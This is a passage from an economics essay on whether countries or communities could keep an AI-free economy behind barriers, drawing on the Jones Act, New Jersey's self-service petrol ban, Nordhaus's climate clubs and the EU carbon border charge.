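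A government could also come to depend on taxes from AI firms that it allows to operate behind a gateway, much as Delaware depends on fees from companies registered there. To shut those firms down without losing revenue, it would have to raise all other taxes by about 5% if the firms provided 5% of its revenue, but by two-thirds if they provided 40%.

Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money on politics. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a US political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026, but neither side is campaigning to keep AI out of the economy.

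Residents can also undermine a barrier by buying from outside. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose over the same period. The programmers may have recovered partly by returning to older methods, but many probably bypassed the block.

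Fines may not stop businesses in the town from secretly buying the $20 accounts. Each business that does so saves $1,980 a year. If the fine is $5,000, the town would need to catch about 40% of offenders each year to make cheating unprofitable.

### Protections that have lasted

Some costly barriers have survived for generations. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949. Irving Reingold, who ran a self-service station there, later recalled selling petrol for 18.9 cents a gallon when his rivals charged 21.9 cents. The rivals persuaded the legislature to ban self-service, officially because of the fire risk. Drivers now tend to like the ban, and in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll nearly three-quarters of residents preferred to have someone else fill their tank. Such bans can still end, as in Oregon, which had a similar one from 1951 but allowed self-service throughout the state in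 2023.

The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships that carry goods between US ports to be American-built and mostly American-owned and crewed. In 2002, the US International Trade Commission estimated that repeal would benefit the economy by $656 million a year. Ryan Kellogg and Richard Sweeney later studied only fuel and found that consumers would have gained $769 million a year in 2018–19 without the law. That is less than $2.50 a year per American, so few people have reason to campaign against the law, while shipyards, shipowners and seafarers' unions have much to lose from repeal.

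The law's supporters also argue that the country needs its own ships and crews in wartime. Competition between countries can therefore strengthen a barrier if it preserves something the armed forces want. A government might similarly protect people who can run power stations or hospitals without AI, in case of a cyberattack.

But a barrier can last even as the industry it was built to protect shrinks. The fleet of large ships covered by the Jones Act fell from 193 in 2000 to fewer than 100, partly because American-built ships are so expensive.

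The town's accountants have some of the same advantages. If ten of them share the $1 million their customers pay, each has $100,000 a year at stake, about 50 times as much as each business. But a shopkeeper is far more likely to notice $1,980 a year than a driver is to notice a few cents a gallon. New Jersey and the Jones Act are good evidence that organised groups can keep a small cost in place, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when the cost grows every year.

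### Border charges and clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed an incentive for countries to cooperate on cutting emissions. The problem is the same as in the game above, since each country would like the others to bear the cost. In his model of 15 regions, voluntary agreements achieved very little because countries did better by staying out. A large club became stable if its members put a small tariff on everything they imported from non-members. With a target carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to persuade nearly every region to join. At $100 a ton, even much higher tariffs didn't work well, because joining cost too much.

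The European Union now has a border charge for carbon, though it differs from Nordhaus's plan. Since January 2026, the charge has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, hydrogen, fertilisers and electricity, partly to stop firms from moving production to countries with weaker climate rules (S&P Global). The price was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the first quarter (Stone (2026), in *EU carbon border levy certificate price confirmed for first quarter of 2026*). If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the importer would owe about €151 at that price once the EU fully phases in the charge. The EU subtracts any carbon price already paid abroad, so exporting countries have a reason to collect the money themselves.

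The EU's carbon border charge has already changed how firms trade. Since April, only authorised importers may bring in the covered goods, according to CMS's *EU CBAM*. But importers don't start buying certificates for their 2026 emissions until February 2027 (European Commission, 2026), so it is too early to know how much the payments will deter anyone. Some signs suggest the charge also influences other governments. In 2025, Turkey passed a law to create a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium, though both had other reasons. The same year, the EU promised the US that it would work on more flexible rules, which suggests that a powerful outsider can bargain its way out of part of the charge.

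An economic firewall could charge for AI content or use Nordhaus's flat tariff. A charge on AI content would need the kind of tracing that has proved difficult for cotton. The flat tariff would be far easier to collect, because customs officers would only need to know which country the goods came from, but it would also apply to some human-made products.

A tariff might still be too small to deter anyone from using AI. Suppose a country's exports to the club equal 10% of its national income, and its exporters bear the whole cost of a 10% tariff. The country would lose 1% of its income, but if AI let it grow by 10% a year instead of 2%, it would make up the loss in about seven weeks. Nordhaus's club works because modest emissions cuts are cheap, whereas giving up advanced AI might not be. A club could also threaten to withhold advanced chips, but only if its members included the countries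 that make the chips and the machinery needed to produce them.

### A community, a country and a group of countries

Size affects both what a barrier can control and how it is likely to end.

| | What it could enforce | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| Community | What its own members use and buy | Members leave, outside customers disappear, or the state withdraws its tolerance |
| Country | Licences, bank transfers, taxes and imports | A rival gets much richer or stronger, or a new government changes the law |
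| Group of countries | The same, plus penalties on countries that open | A large member leaves, or an important AI power never joins |

A separate human economy may be easiest to sustain at the smallest scale, because a community can largely stay out of the competition between countries. If 50,000 people live without AI inside Northland, they can rely on its army, as the Amish rely on America's, and Southland gains no military advantage from their choice. But this works only while most of Northland's people use AI.

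A country can control far more, but it has to provide for its own defence or find an ally that will. It also can't control what happens to the goods it refuses. In the KPMG survey, 45% of the companies that had a shipment stopped under the US law had re-exported it. Such goods probably go to countries without a similar ban, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Redirected Risk* estimates that in 2024 Australia imported $4.82 billion of goods from high-risk Chinese sectors and Japan $6.71 billion. Re-export matters more for a ban that aims to end forced labour everywhere than for one that only aims to protect jobs at home, because flour sent to another country doesn't compete with local millers.

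A group of countries can penalize members that open, but it could collapse quickly. Suppose eight countries of equal size form a club. Each would gain 3 by opening, but would face a penalty of 0.5 from every country still in the club. The first to open would face a total penalty of 3.5 from the other seven, which is more than it would gain. If two open anyway, perhaps after elections, the next would face only 2.5 from the remaining five, so it would benefit from opening, as would every member after it.
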